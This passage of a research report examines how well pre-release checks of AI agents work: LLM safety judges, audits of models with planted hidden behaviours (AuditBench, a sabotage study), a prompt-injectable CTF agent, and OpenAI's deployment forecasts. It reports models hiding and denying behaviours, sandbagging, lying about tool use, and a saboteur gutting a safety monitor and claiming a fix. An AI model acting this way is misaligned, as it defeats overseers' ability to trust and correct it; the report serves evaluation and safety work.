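Im's judges all came from OpenAI and used essentially the same prompt. Two of the three date from April 2025, so newer judges may do better. But the results show that a judge's strictness can change completely with the model and the prompt, so a company should test the exact combination it plans to use.

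### Why other studies report high agreement

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports 92.3% agreement between a GPT-4o judge and the majority view of three annotators on a sample of 300 runs. The judge read the agent's written reasoning and scored, from 0 to 5, how far the agent had rationalised breaking a rule, for instance by deciding that an urgent trip justified a prohibited flight. This judge could find such an argument in the text, whereas Im's judge had to notice that an ordinary cancellation failed to meet a condition.

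Jiang and Tang had also refined the scoring instructions on 50 ambiguous runs beforehand. They report a weighted kappa of 0.817, which gives partial credit when the judge's score is close to the human one. It is therefore not directly comparable with a kappa for safe and unsafe labels.

Judges do well on narrow factual questions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), one agent asked another for a favour, and a judge reported whether the second agent carried out the request, approved it, refused it or took no action. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.97 on 50 cases. The kappa was 0.83 on whether a favour was requested or volunteered, which takes more interpretation.

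Detailed notes for each test also help. Ding and colleagues had experts write down which actions would count as harm in their 250 tasks with a model judge. Given these notes, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.945 on runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.864 on runs by a multi-agent system. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) used grading notes for each subgoal of a task and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. However, it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, and the 0.92 comes from 31 subgoals in only 10 samples.

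The way researchers collect human labels can also raise agreement figures. In *DailySafe* (2026), a Claude Opus 5.5 judge matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 interactions, or 89.7%. The researchers calculated this figure after inspecting the disagreements between the judge and the human labels. Inspection can correct human mistakes, but if reviewers recheck only the disagreements, any changes to the labels can only increase agreement with the judge.

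Good agreement on one set of runs may not carry over to another. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) tested five judges on 5,219 recorded runs from four collections, using the same risk scale for each judge. The table gives the recall of two of them: GLM-5.2, which explains its verdicts, and JEV, a model that returns only fixed-form answers.

| Collection | Share of runs unsafe | Recall of GLM-5.2 | Recall of JEV |
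|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Judge | 53% | 88% | 85% |
| ATBench500 | 50% | 77% | 99% |
| TraceSafe | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| MCPHunt | 22% | 31% | 69% |

MCPHunt covers agents that move data between tool servers when they shouldn't, and its runs are the longest of the four collections. The type of violation or the length of the runs could explain the low recall on MCPHunt, and so could the labels, which Wang and Gao revised for two of the collections. A vendor that tested GLM-5.2 only on R-Judge could truthfully report a recall of 88%, even though the model misses more than two thirds of the violations in MCPHunt.

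The figures in the table leave out runs where the judge gave no valid verdict. This matters most for another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave valid verdicts for only 151 of the 500 runs in ATBench500. It was correct in 98.7% of those 151 runs, but in 29.8% of all 500.

### When unsafe runs are rare

If 5% of an agent's runs are unsafe, a judge that passes every run agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time. That is higher than the 92.3% agreement Jiang and Tang report for their judge on a different task. Im's results on policy compliance are a real example of this problem, since answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels in an estimated 68.8% of runs, and none of the methods Im tested did better.

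The share of runs that are unsafe also affects how good a useful judge looks. The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical judge that catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Share of runs unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Agreement if a judge passes everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% | 50% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 49% | 95% |

The judge makes errors at the same rates in both rows. When unsafe runs are rare, its kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.61, about half of its alarms are false, and its agreement is slightly lower than that of a judge that never flags a run. Ding and colleagues measured their high kappas on systems that caused harm in most tasks. An equally good judge should have a lower kappa and lower precision at a company whose agent rarely breaks the rules.

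The share of unsafe runs can differ widely within one benchmark. In Im's runs without safeguards, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of shop runs, according to the rule. One probable reason is that more of the airline tasks call for a refusal. A single agreement figure for both domains would hide how the judge performs in each.

### Judges that keep to their own idea of safety

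A validator's judge has to apply the company's policy, which may differ from what the judge learned about safety in training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges could adapt to new definitions of safety, using chat prompts instead of agent runs. In one test, they redefined every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. In another, they defined any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral one. On their multilingual prompts, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the new definitions, but only about 5% did.

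The judges were about as accurate without a definition of safety as with the standard one, which suggests that they relied mainly on their training. Alloula and colleagues then asked them to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2", using the same definitions but without mentioning safety. The judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well. They had evidently understood the definitions but applied their own standard when asked what was "safe".

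New facts had more effect when the subject was unfamiliar to the judges. For 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations brought no consistent benefit for prompts with regional terms that were probably already familiar to most of the judges.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges on recorded agent runs and found that they seemed much more responsive to changes in policy. When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, between 32 and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The two studies are compatible, because Weng and colleagues changed how serious a risk had to be to count as a violation but kept the same categories of risk. Judges may adjust their strictness easily but resist a policy that contradicts what they learned is harmful.

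This could help explain why Im's weaker judges passed forbidden cancellations even when given the policy. Cancelling a flight at the customer's request normally counts as good service, and only the airline's policy makes it wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Judges can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues rewrote a policy in several ways, had three people confirm that each version meant the same, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the changes that occurred when a judge received the same prompt again. The remainder averaged 3.5% for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4 mini it was 1.1%, which could be chance. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts.

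GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after a rewrite of the policy than after a plain repeat, so stronger models may have less of this problem. But its verdicts still differed in 6.3% of comparisons between identical prompts. If the measured rate of unsafe runs for an airline's agent falls by a few percentage points between two releases, the agent may have improved, somebody may have edited the policy document, or the judge's verdicts may have varied by chance. Rejudging both sets of runs several times with the same policy text would help distinguish these explanations. Companies often use the same judges to monitor agents after release, so the problem can continue in monitoring.

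Agreement between judges also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess a chatbot's answers. Some of the questions concerned violence, crime and similar harms, and the rest asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two judges.

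For English answers about violence and crime, the judges agreed on safety in 92% of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.60. For regulated advice and automated decisions, they agreed in 74%, but alpha was −0.04, which means agreement was no better than chance. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That position can be reasonable, but a company whose product gives financial advice needs a judge that applies the company's rules.

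Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that the model was better at recognising what an answer contained than at noticing a missing warning. If judges of agents have the same weakness, they will be more likely to miss an omission, such as failing to get the customer's "yes" before changing a booking, than an offensive message.

### What each remedy can fix and what it costs

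Coded rules are the best way to catch violations that depend on a clear condition. A polite conversation or a reworded policy doesn't affect a coded check of the 24-hour limit. But someone has to write and maintain the check, and it needs reliable data on when each customer booked. It also covers only that limit, so the airline would still want a model judge for questions like whether the agent lied about a refund.

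A model judge can't check a rule such as the 24-hour limit without the policy text. But in Im's test, adding the whole document had little effect on the weaker judges and made the strongest one far too strict. The studies with kappas above 0.8 suggest asking the judge narrower questions, with notes on what counts as a violation in each test. For example, the judge could report whether the customer said "yes" before the change, and code could combine that answer with the booking date. This approach requires people to settle the unclear parts of the policy in advance, which can take a lot of work, as it did for Im's annotators.

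Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. In Weng and colleagues' study, the cases affected by rewording the policy mostly differed from judge to judge, so a vote might cancel some of those errors. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Given full records but no policy, GPT-4.1 mini flagged one of Im's 11 forbidden changes, GPT-4.1 flagged two and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged five. A majority vote needs two flags on the same run, so it would have caught at most three, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Failing every run that any judge flagged would have caught five to eight of the forbidden changes, but would also have failed 11 to 16 of the 55 correct runs.

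Extra judges are cheap. Im paid $6.96 for 240 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, or about three cents each. In Wang and Gao's test, GLM-5.2 typically took 33 seconds and cost about 1.5 cents per verdict, while JEV took one second and cost about a fiftieth of a cent. Wang and Gao suggest screening runs with a fast judge like JEV and sending the suspicious ones for closer review. This saves money, but violations that the first judge passes never reach the closer review.

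The same limit applies when the reviewers are people. Suppose the hypothetical judge above assesses 1,000 runs, 50 of them unsafe, and flags about 93, of which 45 are unsafe. Reviewers can manage to read all 93 and remove the 48 or so false alarms. But five unsafe runs remain among the 907 that the judge passed, and reviewers would have to read about 180 runs, on average, to find each one.

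## Testing validators on faults planted in advance

One way to measure a validator's recall is to plant faults in advance and count how many it finds. Software engineers have long tested their checks on ordinary programs this way, putting known bugs into the code and hiding them from the people or tools that look for bugs. A validator that finds 8 of 10 planted faults has a recall of 80% on those faults.

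Engineers can use the share of planted faults that a check catches to estimate how many natural faults remain. If a check catches 80% of the planted faults and finds 12 natural ones, there are probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15 natural faults in total, which leaves 3 to find. The estimate is right only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is a large assumption for AI agents.

A tester can plant a fault in an agent's setup, for example by giving the airline agent a cancellation tool that ignores the booking date. Anyone who reads the right file can see this fault. A tester can also train a behaviour into the language model, such as giving in to any customer who mentions a lawyer. Training stores this behaviour in billions of numerical weights, so no file describes it. To find it, a validator has to provoke it, get a description of it from the model, or look for signs of it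 in the model's internal activity.

### FinBot and its answer key

FinBot, the invoice-processing agent from Praxen's published examples, has faults planted in its setup. OWASP built it for a capture-the-flag contest, in which players practise attacking a deliberately weak system. According to OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application*, the contest focuses on goal manipulation, or getting the agent to serve an attacker's aims.

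Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), completed on 22 May, lists 15 findings, five of them Critical. The first is the fault the contest is about. Anyone can send text to one of FinBot's administrator addresses without logging in, and FinBot adds it to its own instructions under a heading that lets the new text override the rest. Anyone can also switch off the fraud check, and the code that approves payments never checks the amount. FinBot's code fully enforced only one of the 15 rules in the remit, the rule on recording each decision.

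These findings are specific and appear to be correct, but the test wasn't blind. A comment in the code beside the first fault reads "This is intentionally vulnerable", and Praxen quotes it as evidence. The files also included a walkthrough of the attack, which the report cites, and code that records when a player has won. The remit that Praxen's developers supplied for the example also helped, because it names the two vulnerable settings and forbids their misuse (Praxen, 2026, data behind the report). A company writing a remit for its own agent would not know which settings to name.

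Praxen might have found the same faults without these hints, because they are easy to see in the code, but the report can't show this. The report also doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't compare the 15 findings with a list of the faults OWASP planted. Praxen's second *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), from a week later, has 14 findings, seven of them Critical, so neither count is a reliable total.

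Anyone repeating the test blind would have to remove the comments and the walkthrough and get a remit from someone who has not seen the code. They would also need to keep Praxen away from the finished report, which Praxen ships in the same folder as the remit. The language model's training data might still include material on FinBot, because OWASP's *Meet FinBot* page links to a walkthrough. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) introduces a newer version with several agents, which may appear less in current models' training data.

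### How AuditBench plants a behaviour

Researchers who train behaviours into models have taken more care to hide from testers what was planted. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three found it. People can take this test only once per model, though, because afterwards they know the objective.

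*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of people and 56 models instead of one. The agent starts each investigation afresh. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are mild, such as always flattering the user. Others would be serious in a released product, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

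The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. All the main models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first way of implanting a behaviour was to train the model on 3,000 chats in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary chats. The second was to train it on 40,000 invented texts about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way. During the tests, the researchers told every model that it was PRISM-4.

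Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model confessed, then rewrote the answers to remove the confession. The weaker of two training methods taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger method, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and models trained with it confessed less often.

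### One investigation, from first question to ten guesses

One of the 14 behaviours is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, is told that someone has planted a behaviour in PRISM-4 and that it must name the behaviour and what triggers it.

The investigator can always talk to PRISM-4 and write system prompts for it. With these abilities alone it rarely finds this behaviour, because it would have to think of posing as an Anthropic employee. One of the extra tools makes PRISM-4 write the *user's* next message instead of its own. PRISM-4 then writes as users who claim to work at Anthropic, probably because its training data contained many such users. This clue leads the investigator to compare how PRISM-4 treats people from different AI companies, and it notices the favouritism.

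The investigator records the behaviour in a file, with quotations and similar cases that did not trigger it. Automated messages tell it to keep looking even if it is certain. After it has written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), it cuts its list to at most ten guesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, knows the planted behaviour and counts the investigation as a success if any guess captures it. With the user-message tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another.

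Sheshadri and colleagues investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---:|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
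| Batches of answers that the model must continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. The investigator never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. A validator's recall can therefore depend as much on how its agent uses a technique as on the technique itself.

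### Why Petri helped with some behaviours and not others

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates conversations like these. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to try. An airline, for example, could write one about a customer who booked three days ago and gets angrier at each refusal. According to Anthropic, an auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation for traits such as deception.

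Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri with its 106 default seeds. For each of the 56 models, they kept the 50 conversations that the judge rated most concerning or bizarre and let the investigator read summaries of them. Many of the default seeds give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, but none of the 14 behaviours is mainly about that.

The long conversations did help with models that defer to users who are wrong. The investigator identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries and 17 without them. For models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, the investigator identified the behaviour in 37 of 64 runs with Petri and 60 without it.

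Petri's summaries also distracted the investigator. In runs where it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without Petri, and in half of those runs it used the questions to pursue Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. The summaries directly described one model becoming more excitable as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. The 30.9% is therefore a result for one investigator using Petri's default output, not Petri's own recall.

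The result also comes from an old version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. It also warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on an arbitrary choice of seeds. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, took over the project in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), and its *Inspect Petri* now lists over 170 seeds and 38 traits for the judge to score. For release checks, the most useful change may be an add-on called Dish, which, according to Anthropic, can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it will have when deployed.

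### How the planting method changed the result

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the sets of tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training.

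The gap was even wider for the best tool, text continuation. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models that learned from documents. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. Models with natural faults usually haven't been trained on such documents, so the rates above 80% are a poor guide to how often the tool would find those faults.

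No tool helped much on the hardest group, the models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Nine of the twelve extra tools made the investigator less successful on these models, and the best raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools and included those models in the overall results, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are.

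### From these rates to a release check

AuditBench doesn't show that a company auditing a model with ordinary conversation would miss 64.5% of hidden behaviours, because some of the test conditions make detection easier than in a real audit and others make it harder. If a real audit did miss that many, a clean result would be little evidence that the model had no hidden behaviours.

The investigator knew there was a fault to find, so it never had to decide whether the model had one. It also had ten guesses and a grader with the right answer. A company has no such grader, so its staff would have to check all ten guesses, most or all of which could be wrong.

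However, the investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a company could use a stronger one for longer. Repeating the audit would also help find some behaviours. In ordinary conversation with one model, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance, ten independent runs would find the bias at least once about 48% of the time, but they would also produce up to 100 guesses to check.

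The test also used chat models rather than complete agents. PRISM-4 has no booking system, permissions or airline policy. A forbidden cancellation would be easier to confirm than a subtle political bias because it changes a database, but the investigator would first have to set up a situation that provokes it. AuditBench gives no basis for estimating how often a validator would catch such a cancellation.

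The results also can't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm or correctly clear a safe model, because every model it audited had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used the unmodified Llama model to check that training had strengthened each behaviour, but they didn't have the investigator audit it. An investigator that reported ten faults in every model could therefore do well on this test. Its wrong guesses can't be counted as false alarms, because some may describe quirks that Llama already had and the researchers did not remove.

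*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests how common false alarms could be. It used a different auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read sets of 50 answers and could conclude that a model had no hidden quirk. When the unmodified Llama model was questioned directly, the auditor reached that conclusion for only 8% of the sets. For most of the others, it described an imaginary goal of keeping users engaged. Two other prompts raised the share of correct conclusions to 49% and 53%. The false alarms were typically vague, so a careful reviewer might dismiss many of them. But a company that blocked every model with a reported quirk would block harmless ones about half the time or more, depending on the prompt.

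### Newer tests with harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

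Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real release audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each benign one.

This is better evidence about release checks than AuditBench provides, because the auditor had to separate harmful models from harmless ones and many of the conversations involved a coding agent. But the samples were tiny. The auditor caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms on two benign models, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 29% to 100% for recall and from 0% to about 84% for the false-positive rate. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect models that disguise sabotage as honest mistakes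 to be much harder to catch.

The automated part of the audit found only one of the three saboteurs. The software almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries of individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised the results across thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A company that buys an automated report should therefore ask to see the worst runs as well as the average.

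In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on intended to make a model describe the behaviours it had learned. They trained it using hundreds of models with known behaviours so that it would work on new ones. AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. The comparison probably predates the corrected AuditBench results, in which the best existing tool reached 58.0%, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

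Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, the two models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that don't sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. If a validator flagged a model for a single such answer, it would wrongly flag about 82% of the models that don't sandbag after ten independent answers each. The add-on is more useful for comparing rates over many answers. It also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

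*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares five models that each have a hidden behaviour with matched controls. The method trains a small part of each model to show the suspected behaviour openly. All five models learned to do so faster than their controls. However, an auditor can use this method only if they already suspect the right behaviour and have 450 examples of it.

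Researchers have also begun to audit complete agents. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated auditor plays a malicious user to test whether agents that operate a computer's command line help with openly harmful requests drawn from real cases. This is a different problem from finding a behaviour that someone has hidden.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A validator may find planted faults more easily than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as bad medical advice or a false fact. It found that the training left traces that show up when one compares a model's internal activity before and after. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may not leave such a clear trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this difference could make their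 models easier to audit.

Planting a fault can also have unintended side effects. In the first version of AuditBench, some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled and traced it to a mistake in the training data. They then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. A validator could have flagged those models because of the invented replies rather than the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that a model both shows the planted behaviour and keeps its general abilities. According to that paper, the 2025 study of hidden objectives reported only how strongly the model showed the behaviour.

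Some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained to deny what they do, while an airline agent that gives in to angry customers has probably had no such training. A few conversations with a simulated angry customer might expose the fault.

The main advantage of planted faults is that the tester knows what is there. Im's annotators had to settle many disagreements before they had labels to test a judge against. Sheshadri and colleagues knew from the start which behaviour they had trained into each model, and they could test every tool on the same 56 models. This let them discover that adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following up those reports. An auditor working on a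 model with unknown faults could easily have mistaken them for real findings.

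## Comparing pre-release results with behaviour after release

A validator can find planted faults and still predict poorly how an agent will behave with real users. Predictive validity is how well test results forecast behaviour after release. Suppose the airline tests two versions of its agent on simulated customers who all demand a refund. The old version makes forbidden cancellations in 10% of runs and the new one in 20%. Few real customers are so insistent, so both rates will probably be lower after release. The test still has some predictive validity if the new version also makes forbidden cancellations more often with real customers. It has more if the airline can use it to estimate the actual rates.

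Checking either kind of forecast requires measurements taken after release. OpenAI has compared forecasts with such measurements for several of its chat models, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation.

### How Deployment Simulation works

The method replays old conversations with a new model. Suppose someone using GPT-5.2 asked for hotel prices in Lisbon, got an answer, and then asked for the total for three nights. OpenAI's researchers keep the conversation through the second question and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply to replace GPT-5.2's. They choose the conversations at random from recent use, after removing identifying details, so unusual requests rarely appear.

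An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add anything important to their list and write instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows a particular kind of misbehaviour. They freeze the instructions and use the share of replies the grader flags as their forecast. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

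*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the paper has forecasts for the other three. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 11 categories of harmful content or conversations, such as harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

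### Predicting the direction of a change

A company deciding on a release would first want to know which problems will get worse. The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine categories, so three releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. The gap was smaller across all 27 comparisons, where Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

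Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. Every model scored zero, the best possible score, on those prompts, so the tests could not detect any change, although the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. A test suite that an agent always passes is likewise unable to detect changes in how often the agent behaves unsafely.

The result of 12 out of 13 is less useful for a release decision than it looks, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by at least 1.5 times. A company would want to know how often a *predicted* large change is right. Going by the published rates, Deployment Simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. One of those 10 was self-harm content in GPT-5.2, where the rate fell by about 80% in the simulation but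 by only 9% after release.

### Predicting the rate itself

The researchers express the error of a forecast as a factor:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast rate}}{\text{real rate}}, \frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast rate}}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

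| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

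Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Its rate tripled after release, to about 21 times the simulation's forecast, which was low enough to make the problem look nearly solved.

The researchers also tried forecasting without simulation, by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the other 9. This is partly unavoidable, since a forecast of no change will be close to correct when the rate changes little. But the simulation also forecast that the rate of untrue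 facts would halve, when it actually rose by a fifth.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the figures above come from a version it registered after release. The team registered its first forecasts before release, on 6 March. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind to the results, which matters most for honesty, but they are weaker evidence that the method works in time for a release decision. The forecasts from 6 March did not clearly beat "no change" (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

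### Where the large errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release period. Because both the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this, but the study doesn't include a later release to test the fix.

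Rates also vary from week to week while the model stays the same, and in a typical category this variation was larger than the change in the average rate from one model to the next. Users may not be the only cause, because OpenAI sometimes changes a model's instructions after release. An airline that compares its agent's violations before and after an update could similarly blame the update for a rise caused by a week of cancelled flights.

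### Faults that the forecast and the check both miss

The same graders measured the forecast and the outcome, which makes the two rates comparable, but any fault the graders can't recognise is missing from both. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 500 of every 100,000 replies, before and after release, and the graders catch 40% of the lies. The forecast and the measured outcome would both be 200 per 100,000 replies, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate is two and a half times as high.

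The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's private reasoning, which may show that a false statement is a lie rather than a mistake. If a newer model wrote down less of this evidence, its measured rate of lying could fall even if it were no more honest. Labelling a sample of replies by another method would help detect both problems.

The search for new kinds of fault also relies on an untested assumption, that the audit finds every new fault that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The researchers used this assumption to predict that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above about 3 cases per 100,000, and their audit of real conversations found none. The only evidence for the assumption is one retrospective success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. That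 fault was fairly common, so planting rarer ones among the replies would be a better test.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. The researchers therefore recommend keeping adversarial tests for rare and serious risks.

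The main study also provides little evidence about an agent like the airline's. It used ChatGPT conversations from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products. It also simulated only the next reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but an airline agent may refuse a customer twice and give in the third time.

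### Agents with tools

A separate experiment in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* comes closer to the airline's situation. The researchers took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 take over at the last turn. Another model imitated the tools. A database of earlier tool calls helped make its imitation so realistic, and it could also use the original run, a copy of the code from the time and read-only access to network services.

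As a check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own records. The simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, with differences just about within the margin of error. The simulation of GPT-5.5 indicated that it would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The study doesn't compare that forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after its release. So the experiment supports the claim that the simulated tools are realistic, but it doesn't establish that the method predicts how agents behave after release. The tools may also be less realistic in the cases that matter most, when an agent misbehaves in a new way. Such an agent is likely to take a very different path from the original run, which makes that run less useful to the imitating model. For example, if the old airline agent never tried to change a passenger's name, its records would not show how the booking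 system responds.

### Forecasts from public conversations

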